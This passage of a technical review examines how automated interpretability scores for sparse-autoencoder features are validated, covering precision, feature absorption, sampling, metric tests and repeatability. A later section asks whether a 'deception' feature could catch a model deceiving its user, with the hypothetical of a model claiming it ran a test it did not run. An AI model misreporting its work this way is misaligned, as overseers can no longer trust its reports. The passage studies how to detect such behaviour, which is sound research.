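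Human judges have the same problem. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, check labels for neurons in image models. The researchers estimated that the workers were wrong about 23% of the time. If a property appears in 5% of images and three workers with this error rate vote on each image, only a quarter of the images that get a majority of yes votes actually have the property.

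The researchers used Bayes' rule, rather than a vote count, to calculate the probability that the property is present. With a prior of 0.05, three votes out of three give a probability of 0.66, and two out of three give 0.15. Using these probabilities instead of a yes or no cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which could easily be false if a label is ambiguous.

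### Replacing part of a model with its labels

Low precision matters if someone uses a label to predict a feature's activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this by replacing part of a small model, Pythia 160M, with predictions based on labels. They first trained a transcoder, a network built like an SAE but designed to predict a layer's output from its input. At each token, 32 of its 32,768 features were active.

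They then removed the half of the transcoder that calculates feature activations. In its place, Llama 3 8B read each feature's label and a piece of text, and predicted how active the feature was at the last token. The rest of the transcoder turned these predictions into a layer output, which Pythia used to predict the next token. If the labels contained enough information, Pythia would do this about as well as before. The main test covered 10,000 pieces of text and needed 327 million activation predictions.

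When every transcoder feature was simulated, Pythia predicted text only about as well as an earlier version that had seen 10 to 15% of its training data. Replacing the transcoder's output with zeros had a similar effect. Part of the decline came from the transcoder, since even with the true activations the model performed like a version trained on 25% of the data. Paulo and Belrose repeated the experiment with an SAE and got similar results.

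They attribute the failure mainly to false alarms. On average, the scorer wrongly accepted about 20% of inactive features, or about 6,500 at each token, where only 32 are active. Even if it had caught all 32, fewer than 1% of its positive predictions would have been right. A scorer that wrongly accepted only 1% of inactive features would still produce about 320 false positives per token. A predictor that called every feature inactive would be correct for about 99.9% of features but would identify none of the active ones.

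Paulo and Belrose tried to correct the predictions by rescaling each feature's predicted activations to match the distribution of its true ones. The main effect was to set most predictions to zero, which acts as a prior in favour of inactivity. This removed many false positives but also many correct predictions. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

The rescaling was uncertain. The researchers were limited to predictions for 10,000 tokens, and a typical feature is active on about ten of those. When they used the true distribution from the same 10,000 tokens instead of one from a larger sample, the simulated features did better than zeros. More predictions might therefore have improved the main result.

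The 20% rate of false alarms also reflects both labels that are too broad and a fairly small scorer that misapplies them. The experiment can't separate the two causes, and a stronger scorer would probably have done better. The combined rate is still the relevant one for anyone who relies on a label, unless they can apply it more accurately than the scorer did.

Detection scores were still informative, since features with higher scores had fewer false alarms and misses in the simulation. When the researchers replaced only some features, replacing the highest-scoring ones did slightly less damage than setting the same share to zero, while replacing randomly chosen ones did more. The scores ranked the labels correctly, but even the better labels were not precise enough for the task.

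### What inactivity shows

Researchers may also want to conclude from a feature's inactivity that a process is absent. For example, they might hope to rule out deception because a "deception" feature is inactive. Inactivity multiplies the odds that the label applies by

P(inactive | label applies) / P(inactive | label does not apply)

For a rarely active feature, the denominator is almost 1, so the result is close to 1 minus the precision. The hypothetical feature's result is 0.84, which barely changes the odds. To reduce the odds tenfold, a feature would need a precision of about 0.9. A feature that misses a fifth of the contexts that fit its label loses only a fifth of its selectivity, but its inactivity can reduce the odds at most fivefold.

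One cause of such misses is feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues gave it that name after finding that a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". They reproduced the effect in a toy setting with four known properties, the first present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly.

The researchers then changed the second property so that it occurred only when the first was present, just as the word "short" always begins with S. One of the SAE's features now responded to the first property only when the second was absent. Another responded to the second property, but its decoder direction was the sum of the two properties' directions.

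When two properties occur together, the sparsity penalty leads training to favour a single feature for both. Suppose every feature's direction has length 1 and the two properties' directions are at right angles. When both properties are present at strength 1, two separate features need a total activation of 2 to rebuild them. A single feature that points along their sum rebuilds the same activity with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

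In this toy setting, the first feature misses a fifth of the cases in which its property is present. When the feature is inactive, the probability of the property falls from 25% to about 6%, so inactivity is evidence that the property is absent. But the second property is also present in every missed case, so someone looking for the two properties together would never find them by watching the first feature.

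To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a token's first letter from the model's internal activity. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for that letter were inactive. A token counted as an absorption if a different feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer:

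absorption rate = absorptions / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features or with fewer features active at each token. In the sparsest SAEs, first-letter features tended to be seldom active on words starting with the wrong letter, but they missed many words starting with the right one. In less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer words but were active on the wrong letter more often, so changing the sparsity only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

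The measured rates are probably too low, because the method doesn't count cases in which the main feature is weakly active or several features share the absorbed information. The evidence comes from a spelling task, chosen because its answers are easy to check, but the explanation isn't specific to spelling. A general feature for deception could likewise be inactive on a common type of deception that has its own feature.

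Reading several features together can help. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their main Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A second Arabic feature was active on exactly those examples. Researchers can combine features this way once they know which ones to include, but the main feature's catalog page gives them no reason to look for the others.

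Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using labels. They tested each feature on ten texts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote to resemble 15 shortened activating examples. Before testing, they removed features that had fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and features that were often inactive on the shortened examples.

Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. But a good interpretability score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a version of detection, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

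To check whether the generated texts were just poor imitations, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with genuine activating examples and unrelated texts. People who did not know which texts were which judged 79% of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. Poor imitation therefore does not seem to explain why the texts failed to activate the feature.

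The averages are probably still too high for most purposes. Ten of the 15 examples were the feature's strongest, so the generated texts resemble the text that activates it most strongly. The filters removed 79% of features from the million-feature SAEs, including all the rare ones. A label also usually covers more than close copies of the examples. When the researchers added automated labels to the prompt in early trials, the generated texts were less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to overly general or imprecise labels.

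### Cheaper estimates for a whole corpus

The most direct way to measure precision is to search ordinary text for contexts that fit the label and count how many activate the feature. Turner, Jermyn and Batson describe an attempt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). For each of four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. A feature counted as detecting the concept if it was active anywhere in the snippet.

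This approach avoids the biases of generated text, because the model only has to recognise a concept, not invent all the ways it might appear. But even 160,000 snippets contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that feature's sensitivity. A concept that occurs in one snippet in 100,000 would appear only once or twice in a sample of that size.

Importance sampling makes such a search cheaper by checking more of the contexts that are likely to matter. Researchers draw context x with probability g(x) instead of the uniform probability 1/N, where N is the number of contexts in the corpus. They then multiply each result by a weight:

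weight = (1/N) / g(x)

A context that was ten times as likely to be sampled gets a tenth of the weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The detection test is a simple case of this, since it samples activating contexts far more heavily than inactive ones and the formula for b at the start of this section gives the weights.

Detection lacks a way to find the inactive contexts that fit the label. Suppose a model that needs little compute, such as the one used for embedding scores, picks out the 10,000 contexts from the million that are most likely to fit. This pool includes 4,900 of the 5,000 that actually do. The researchers check 500 contexts from the pool and 500 from the other 990,000, so each checked context represents 20 in the pool or 1,980 outside it. The standard error of the estimated total is about 500, or 10%. A uniform sample would need about 20,000 contexts to match that precision.

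The gain in efficiency depends heavily on the model that selects the pool. If the pool contained only 4,000 of the 5,000 fitting contexts, the standard error would be about 1,400, and the method would be only two and a half times as efficient as uniform sampling. Each fitting context sampled from the remainder adds 1,980 to the estimate, so the contexts that the model misses account for most of the uncertainty.

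*Beyond Top Activations* applied the idea to image models. Checking one neuron's label against all 50,000 images in a standard collection would have cost about $600. The researchers chose which images to show people using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. They favoured images whose activation and SigLIP estimate both suggested a large contribution to the correlation between the two. They made one draw in five uniformly at random, so that any image could be selected.

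This reduced the number of images they needed by a factor of about 13. Together with the Bayesian treatment of ratings, it made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper, at $2.16 per label. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also tried choosing images by activation alone. That worked less well than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling, so it may be a reasonable fallback when no lightweight model can judge the label.

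The researchers then evaluated 1,000 labels from five labelling methods. Labels from the best method, the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activity across all images. Newer methods based on large language models did not beat simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced labels that were too narrow. SAE features would probably have done better than these neurons.

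For language models, a scorer can replace the paid workers. At the detection price above, checking 1,000 contexts costs about 6 cents per feature, and 20,000 costs about $1.18. But importance sampling doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. A scorer that wrongly accepts 5% of contexts would accept about 25 of the 500 sampled from the remainder. After weighting, those 25 would add almost 50,000 contexts to a true total of 5,000. Researchers could have people or a stronger model check them before applying the weights.

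## Tests of the scores themselves

Scores can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect from the scores alone. Researchers have looked for such errors by deliberately damaging good labels, labelling features of untrained models, and scoring the same features more than once.

### Labels damaged on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics, most of them from earlier studies. Each metric compares a unit's activations on a set of inputs with a record of which inputs the label applies to. Their example is an imaginary neuron that is active only on pets, tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

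| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union is the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It is the only column in which "pet" scores higher than every other label. "Animal" also has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" also have perfect precision.

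The researchers turned this example into two general tests. The missing-labels test takes a correct list and changes a random half of its positive entries to negative, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random negative entries to positive until the number of positives has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. Both changes should lower the score. A metric passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases.

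The tests used simulated units whose activity matches the label exactly, and real units in image models and GPT-2. Five metrics passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall across all cut-offs. Two had mixed results and eleven failed.

The GPT-2 tests used output neurons that each predict one common token, so the researchers knew the correct labels. For GPT-2 XL, the score fell in this share of cases:

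| Metric | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 98.7% | 100% |
| F1 score | 97.9% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 49.5% | 100% |
| Recall | 99.6% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.6% | 9.5% |
| AUROC | 96.0% | 49.1% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 74.7% | 50.7% |

Metrics fail the extra-labels test mainly because activity is rare. Take a unit that is active in a share a of contexts, and a label that matches it exactly. Doubling the label adds an equal number of wrong contexts. Recall stays at 1, while the share of inactive contexts that the label excludes falls by a / (1 − a). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so it falls by

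a / [2(1 − a)]

The score falls by 0.056 for a unit active in 10% of contexts, by 0.005 at 1% and by 0.0005 at 0.1%. AUROC has the same weakness, because the label still excludes nearly all inactive contexts. Intersection over union falls by 0.5 at any frequency, because the label now applies to twice as many contexts as activate the unit.

Top-and-random correlation fails because the random inputs seldom include any of the extra positives. The researchers took 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 at random. If the extra positives make up 1% of all inputs, there is a 22% chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one, and the score fell in 22.6% of simulations. If they make up 0.1%, the chance is 2.5%, and the score fell in 2.7% of simulations.

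Ordinary correlation avoids the problem if the inputs are a fair sample of the corpus. For a rarely active unit and a yes-or-no label, the correlation is close to √(recall × precision), so it falls when a label becomes too broad. For the hypothetical feature in the previous section, it would be 0.36 with the original label and 0.11 with the label ten times broader.

These results apply to most common scores. Detection with equal numbers of active and inactive passages measures balanced accuracy, and some versions of detection and fuzzing report AUROC. Simulation scores usually come from top-and-random samples. Clarity and responsiveness also use AUROC, but with the activation as the predictor and the label as the truth. This reversed AUROC fails the missing-labels test instead, so it can favour narrow labels.

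A related problem is that scores based on generated text usually treat every corpus text as a negative, although some fit the label. Metrics that fail the missing-labels test are less affected by these mislabeled texts, so they suit this data, but Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on them alone. One remedy is to estimate precision from generated text and recall from the corpus, as Huang and colleagues did, and combine the two in an F1 score.

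The verdict on balanced accuracy depends partly on how large a fall must be to count. On the output neurons of one image model, the score fell by more than 0.001 in 23% of cases but by more than 0.0001 in almost all of them. Even such a small fall would be informative with complete data and perfect labelling, but chance variation would hide it in a test with a few dozen passages.

Random extra positives are also harder to detect than some realistic mistakes. When the researchers replaced labels with real broader categories, balanced accuracy still failed the test, but it fell in 65% of cases, compared with none when they added random positives to the same labels.

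### Neurons with a known function

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric could match neurons to their correct labels. They mostly used output neurons, whose function is known from the class or token they predict. They scored every combination of neuron and label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

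The table shows the average over ten settings and the individual results for two of them. In the first, the neurons and labels covered 1,000 image classes. In the second, the researchers added neurons and labels for 400 broader categories.

| Metric | Ten settings | 1,000 classes | Broader categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
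| F1 score | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

When the wrong labels named unrelated classes, any of these metrics could be used to find the right one. The metrics differed when some of the wrong labels were broader or narrower versions of the right one, a mistake explainers often make. Balanced accuracy does nearly as well as the F1 score on average, so a metric that fails the extra-labels test can still be useful for choosing from a fixed list.

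Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, at 0.87, but its ranking collapsed in one setting when the researchers added 1 to every activation. Adding a constant doesn't change correlation, so they recommend correlation.

The ranking may not carry over to hidden neurons or SAE features, which may not have a single correct label. Passing the two tests is also only a minimum requirement, because they show whether a metric responds to a label's breadth, not whether the scorer applied the label correctly.

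Some evidence suggests that comparisons between groups of features can hold when the text sample changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated its simulation scores using only random text. The scores were much lower than on top-and-random samples, but the SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers.

### Features of models that learned nothing

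A label can describe a feature accurately even if the feature owes nothing to the model's training. To see whether automated scores reflect what a model has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on normal language models with SAEs trained on randomised ones. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. There were five versions of each model:

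- the trained model
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers, which had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared

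Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

Two earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported that automated scores distinguished well between the two in one-layer models, which Heap and colleagues think fits their results for small models. Another team found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that language differs from chess because its concepts tend to be sparse. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and expresses a concept whenever it appears,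 but a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

This suggests how a random model could have features that are easy to label. Suppose a token's embedding x is a sum of a few active properties, so that x = Dz, where z is a mostly zero list of properties and D contains their directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

After multiplication by a layer's weights, the same properties are still present in new directions, and an SAE can recover them. Real layers do more than multiply by weights. In toy experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that such networks preserve sparse structure and may even add to it, but they did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

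They did find a difference that the scores did not show. For each feature, they used entropy to measure how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that features there depend less on single words. In the randomised models, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so many features probably responded to only one or a few tokens.

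Labels can be correct even when features from a random model score about as well as those from a trained one. If a feature in a random model is active on the word "river" and nowhere else, the label "the word 'river'" has perfect recall and precision and deserves a high score. But the feature's activity would not show that the model had learned anything about rivers. A high average score is therefore good evidence that labels fit the text, but not that training produced the features.

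Similar average scores also do not show that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion, and their entropy results are evidence against it. They tested only one family of models, one corpus and one explainer. Their main score, fuzzing, marks the tokens for the scorer, which makes single-token features especially easy to score.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but randomised part of the SAE. Their test was similar to detection and used 50 activating and 50 inactive texts for each of 200 features. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Features from this SAE scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

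The restricted SAE could still learn a good deal, which makes this similarity less surprising. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was also free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

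Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. The small gap between 0.87 and 0.90 shows that the score is a poor guide to how closely an SAE's directions match any that the model uses. The result for the random encoder suggests that the score is more informative about when the features are active.

### Scoring the same features again

A useful score should also be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features per experiment by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The features came from SAEs for two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a multilingual Swiss model. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time:

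- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases

They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

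The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the test. Suppose the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. If repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. If the repeated scores also have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues follow a convention that rates values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

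Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

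Changing the passages had a large effect on every score, while paraphrasing a label had a fairly small effect except in fuzzing. An intraclass correlation (ICC) near zero means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance or because of how a test is set up.

Much of the instability in detection probably comes from the size of the test, which used about ten activating and ten inactive texts. If the scorer changes its answer on one text, balanced accuracy moves by 0.05. That is about the same as the standard deviation between features within a draw. Averaging several draws would help. If errors are independent, the ICC for an average of n draws is

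n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

Based on the detection ICCs in the table, Pythia would need about 14 draws to reach an ICC of 0.75, and Apertus would need about 40. Paulo and colleagues use 200 passages per label, so their detection scores are probably more repeatable than these.

The simulation results are harder to explain by sampling alone. Across the five draws, the average simulation score for about 240 Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. If each feature had been given a separate random sample, chance would move this average by only about 0.02. Something must have affected many features at once, so the low ICC may partly reflect the experiment's set-up. Average purity scores also varied, from 0.30 to 0.62, while average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

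Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged only 0.53 to 0.57, barely above chance, which leaves little real difference between features to measure. Paulo and colleagues' median of 0.76 suggests that their version works better. The low ICCs are therefore good evidence against this implementation but weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

A feature's score can change even when its labels barely do. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical labels, but simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Researchers therefore can't check a score's stability by comparing labels.

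### Pipeline choices and SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues also asked whether these choices matter more than the design of the SAE. They compared three designs and used a statistical model that treats each score as an overall average plus separate contributions from the feature, the SAE design and the parts of the procedure. They then estimated how much each part varied. The shares for Pythia and Apertus were:

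| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38%, 39% | 60%, 46% | 48%, 29% | 24%, 23% |
| Draw | 50%, 47% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 8% | 63%, 62% |
| Explainer | 5%, 5% | 11%, 9% | 11%, 6% | 7%, 9% |
| Wording | 4%, 5% | 8%, 13% | 29%, 57% | 7%, 5% |
| SAE design | 2%, 3% | 1%, 15% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 1% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for some of these shares, but there too the procedure accounts for far more variation than the SAE design does.

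The shares add up to about 100% without the features' contribution, so they don't show how much of a score depends on the feature. The shares also depend on which options the researchers chose. Adding a very different corpus would raise the corpus share. Including neurons as a fourth "design" would probably raise the design share, because Paulo and colleagues found much lower detection scores for neurons than for SAE features.

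The procedure matters most when readers compare scores from different papers. Scoring two SAEs with the same corpus, explainer and test removes much of the variation that the procedure causes. When van der Ben and colleagues did this for Pythia, the largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation. The same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing and 0.10 on purity.

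Some of the variation in scores between corpora may be real. The researchers point out that a feature responding to encyclopedia text may deserve a different score on computer code. They think this is unlikely to explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, since both contain general web text. But the Pile is more varied than C4, so some features could still behave differently on the two.

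The experiments covered one layer of each model and used one scorer. All passages were 32 tokens long, too short to test features that depend on earlier text. The Pile sample contained 320,000 tokens, and only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features had ten activating passages in it. Larger samples with longer passages would probably make the scores more stable, but these experiments don't show by how much.

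### Average scores and single features

An average over many features can be reliable even if the individual scores are noisy, because independent errors tend to cancel out. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares 100 neurons from a model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once with 100 from an ordinary model of the same width. In a test similar to detection, with ten texts that activated each neuron and ten that didn't, the average score was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.667 for the ordinary one. Twenty texts are too few to score a single neuron reliably, but a gap of 0.2 between averages over 100 neurons is very unlikely to be due to chance.

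Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect all the features in the same way. If an explainer tends to write labels that are too broad, balanced accuracy will be too high for all of them. Heap and colleagues' results also show why a high average score should be compared with the score from a randomised model before anyone treats it as evidence of learning. Small gaps between SAE designs call for even more caution, because the ranking can change with the metric.

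Picking out the best individual features is much less reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different runs. Two random sets of ten from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average, and the top tens from different draws overlapped about that much or less when ranked by simulation, detection or purity. Paraphrasing changed the ranking far less. On Apertus, about nine of the top ten features by simulation or detection stayed the same.

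An ICC also gives a rough estimate of how much of a feature's distance above the average will remain on a second test. With Pythia's detection ICC of 0.18, a feature that scores 0.10 above average on one draw should score only about 0.02 above average on the next. Quoting the original scores of a catalog's top features therefore overstates how good the features are. Scoring those features again on new passages gives a fairer estimate.

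Choosing between several labels for one feature is safer, as long as the researcher tests them all on the same passages. If one label is broader than another, the researcher also needs hard negatives or a metric that passes the extra-labels test.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat their scoring, usually with new draws, before interpreting differences. Their "stability check" requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice the overlap between top features expected by chance. The second threshold is lenient because, with 250 features, two top-ten lists could meet it while sharing fewer than one feature on average.

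They also recommend that papers report five things:

- the corpus, including its size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scorer, which the study kept fixed. Papers should name the scorer too, since a different one can give the same labels different scores. They should also report the activation frequencies that readers need to estimate selectivity.

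## From a text label to a cognitive process

Catalog scores measure how well a label fits the text on which a feature is active. People who consult a catalog often want to know what the model is doing, for instance whether it is reasoning or deceiving someone. To find out, they must also infer the process from the text, and even a perfect score doesn't test that inference.

### Three meanings of "deception"

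Activity in a feature labelled "deception" could mean any of three things:

| Reading | Example |
|---|---|
| The text is about deception | The model reads an encyclopedia article on fraud |
| The model represents someone as deceptive | It reads a story in which a salesman hides a car's faults, though no word in the passage refers to lying |
| The model is deceiving someone | It tells a user that it ran a test when it did not |

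A model can summarise an article on fraud honestly, and it can mislead a user without using any word related to deception. Detection and fuzzing test whether a feature responds to language about deception. They may also test whether it responds to passages in which someone is lying, if the scorer can recognise the lie from the passage. They can't use an ordinary corpus to test whether the feature is active when the model itself is deceiving someone, because other people wrote that text and the model only reads it.

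Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, from a website that assesses interpretability claims, points out that a "deception" feature should stay inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical examples, but that researchers rarely check whether it does.

A feature that responds only to the topic can still look like a detector of the process. Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are about deception. The model deceives the user in 100 of them, half on that topic and half on others. The feature is active in 80% of responses about deception and 0.1% of the rest, whether or not the model is being honest:

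| Topic of response | Responses | Model deceives | Feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1,000 | 50 | 800 |
| Anything else | 99,000 | 50 | 99 |

The feature's selectivity for the topic of deception is 800. It is active in 40% of the deceptive responses and 0.86% of the honest ones, so its selectivity for deceiving is about 47, but only because deceptive responses are more often about deception. Among responses on the same topic, its selectivity for deceiving is exactly 1.

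The probability that the model is deceiving when the feature is active has two parts:

P(deceiving | active) = P(topic | active) × P(deceiving | topic) + P(other | active) × P(deceiving | other)

This gives 0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.0005, or about 4%. The formula holds when the feature's activity doesn't change the probability of deception once the topic is known. A detection test can help estimate P(topic | active), but no catalog records how often the model deceives people on each topic.

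### Features for "reasoning"

Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning. They typically compare a feature's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on other text, and pick the features that differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether such features track reasoning or just the words that tend to accompany it. Two of them had earlier worked on revising labels with close negatives. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the study as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

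They selected features in three steps:

1. They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning texts came from either a set of hard maths problems with worked solutions or a set of questions on many subjects.
2. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text.
3. They ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations:

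d = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect. Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning texts, the average d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. A feature with a large d can still be poor at detecting reasoning texts. In one set of 100 features from Gemma 3 4B, the average d was 0.83, but a reasoning text activated a feature more strongly than an ordinary text only about 67% of the time.

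Ma and colleagues then tried to activate the features without any reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A typical insertion was three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of doing this and classified each feature by the largest effect. Some of the results, out of 100 features each, were:

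| Model and reasoning texts | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17, maths | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

According to the abstract, 45% to 90% of features have at least a small effect. The appendix reports a wider range, from 43% in two Gemma 2 experiments to 95% and 96% in two experiments that ranked features by other measures.

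With 500 texts in each group, even an effect of 0.2 would seldom arise by chance, so trying eight methods doesn't explain the results. But a small effect shows only that the inserted words matter somewhat. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting them raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so a few very active features probably account for much of the match in averages.

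A feature that activates on "wait" or "therefore" may still track reasoning, since these words are evidence that someone is reasoning. The harder test is whether it activates on reasoning but not on other text that uses similar language.

### Counterexamples

Ma and colleagues applied this harder test to features on which the inserted words had a negligible effect, taking at most 20 from each experiment and 248 in total. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read each feature's strongest examples and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

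- text without reasoning that should activate the feature
- paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature, with the same meaning but different wording

A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three false alarms and three misses.

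None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given". The paper illustrates a false alarm with a complaint, beginning with "Okay", about a noisy coffee machine.

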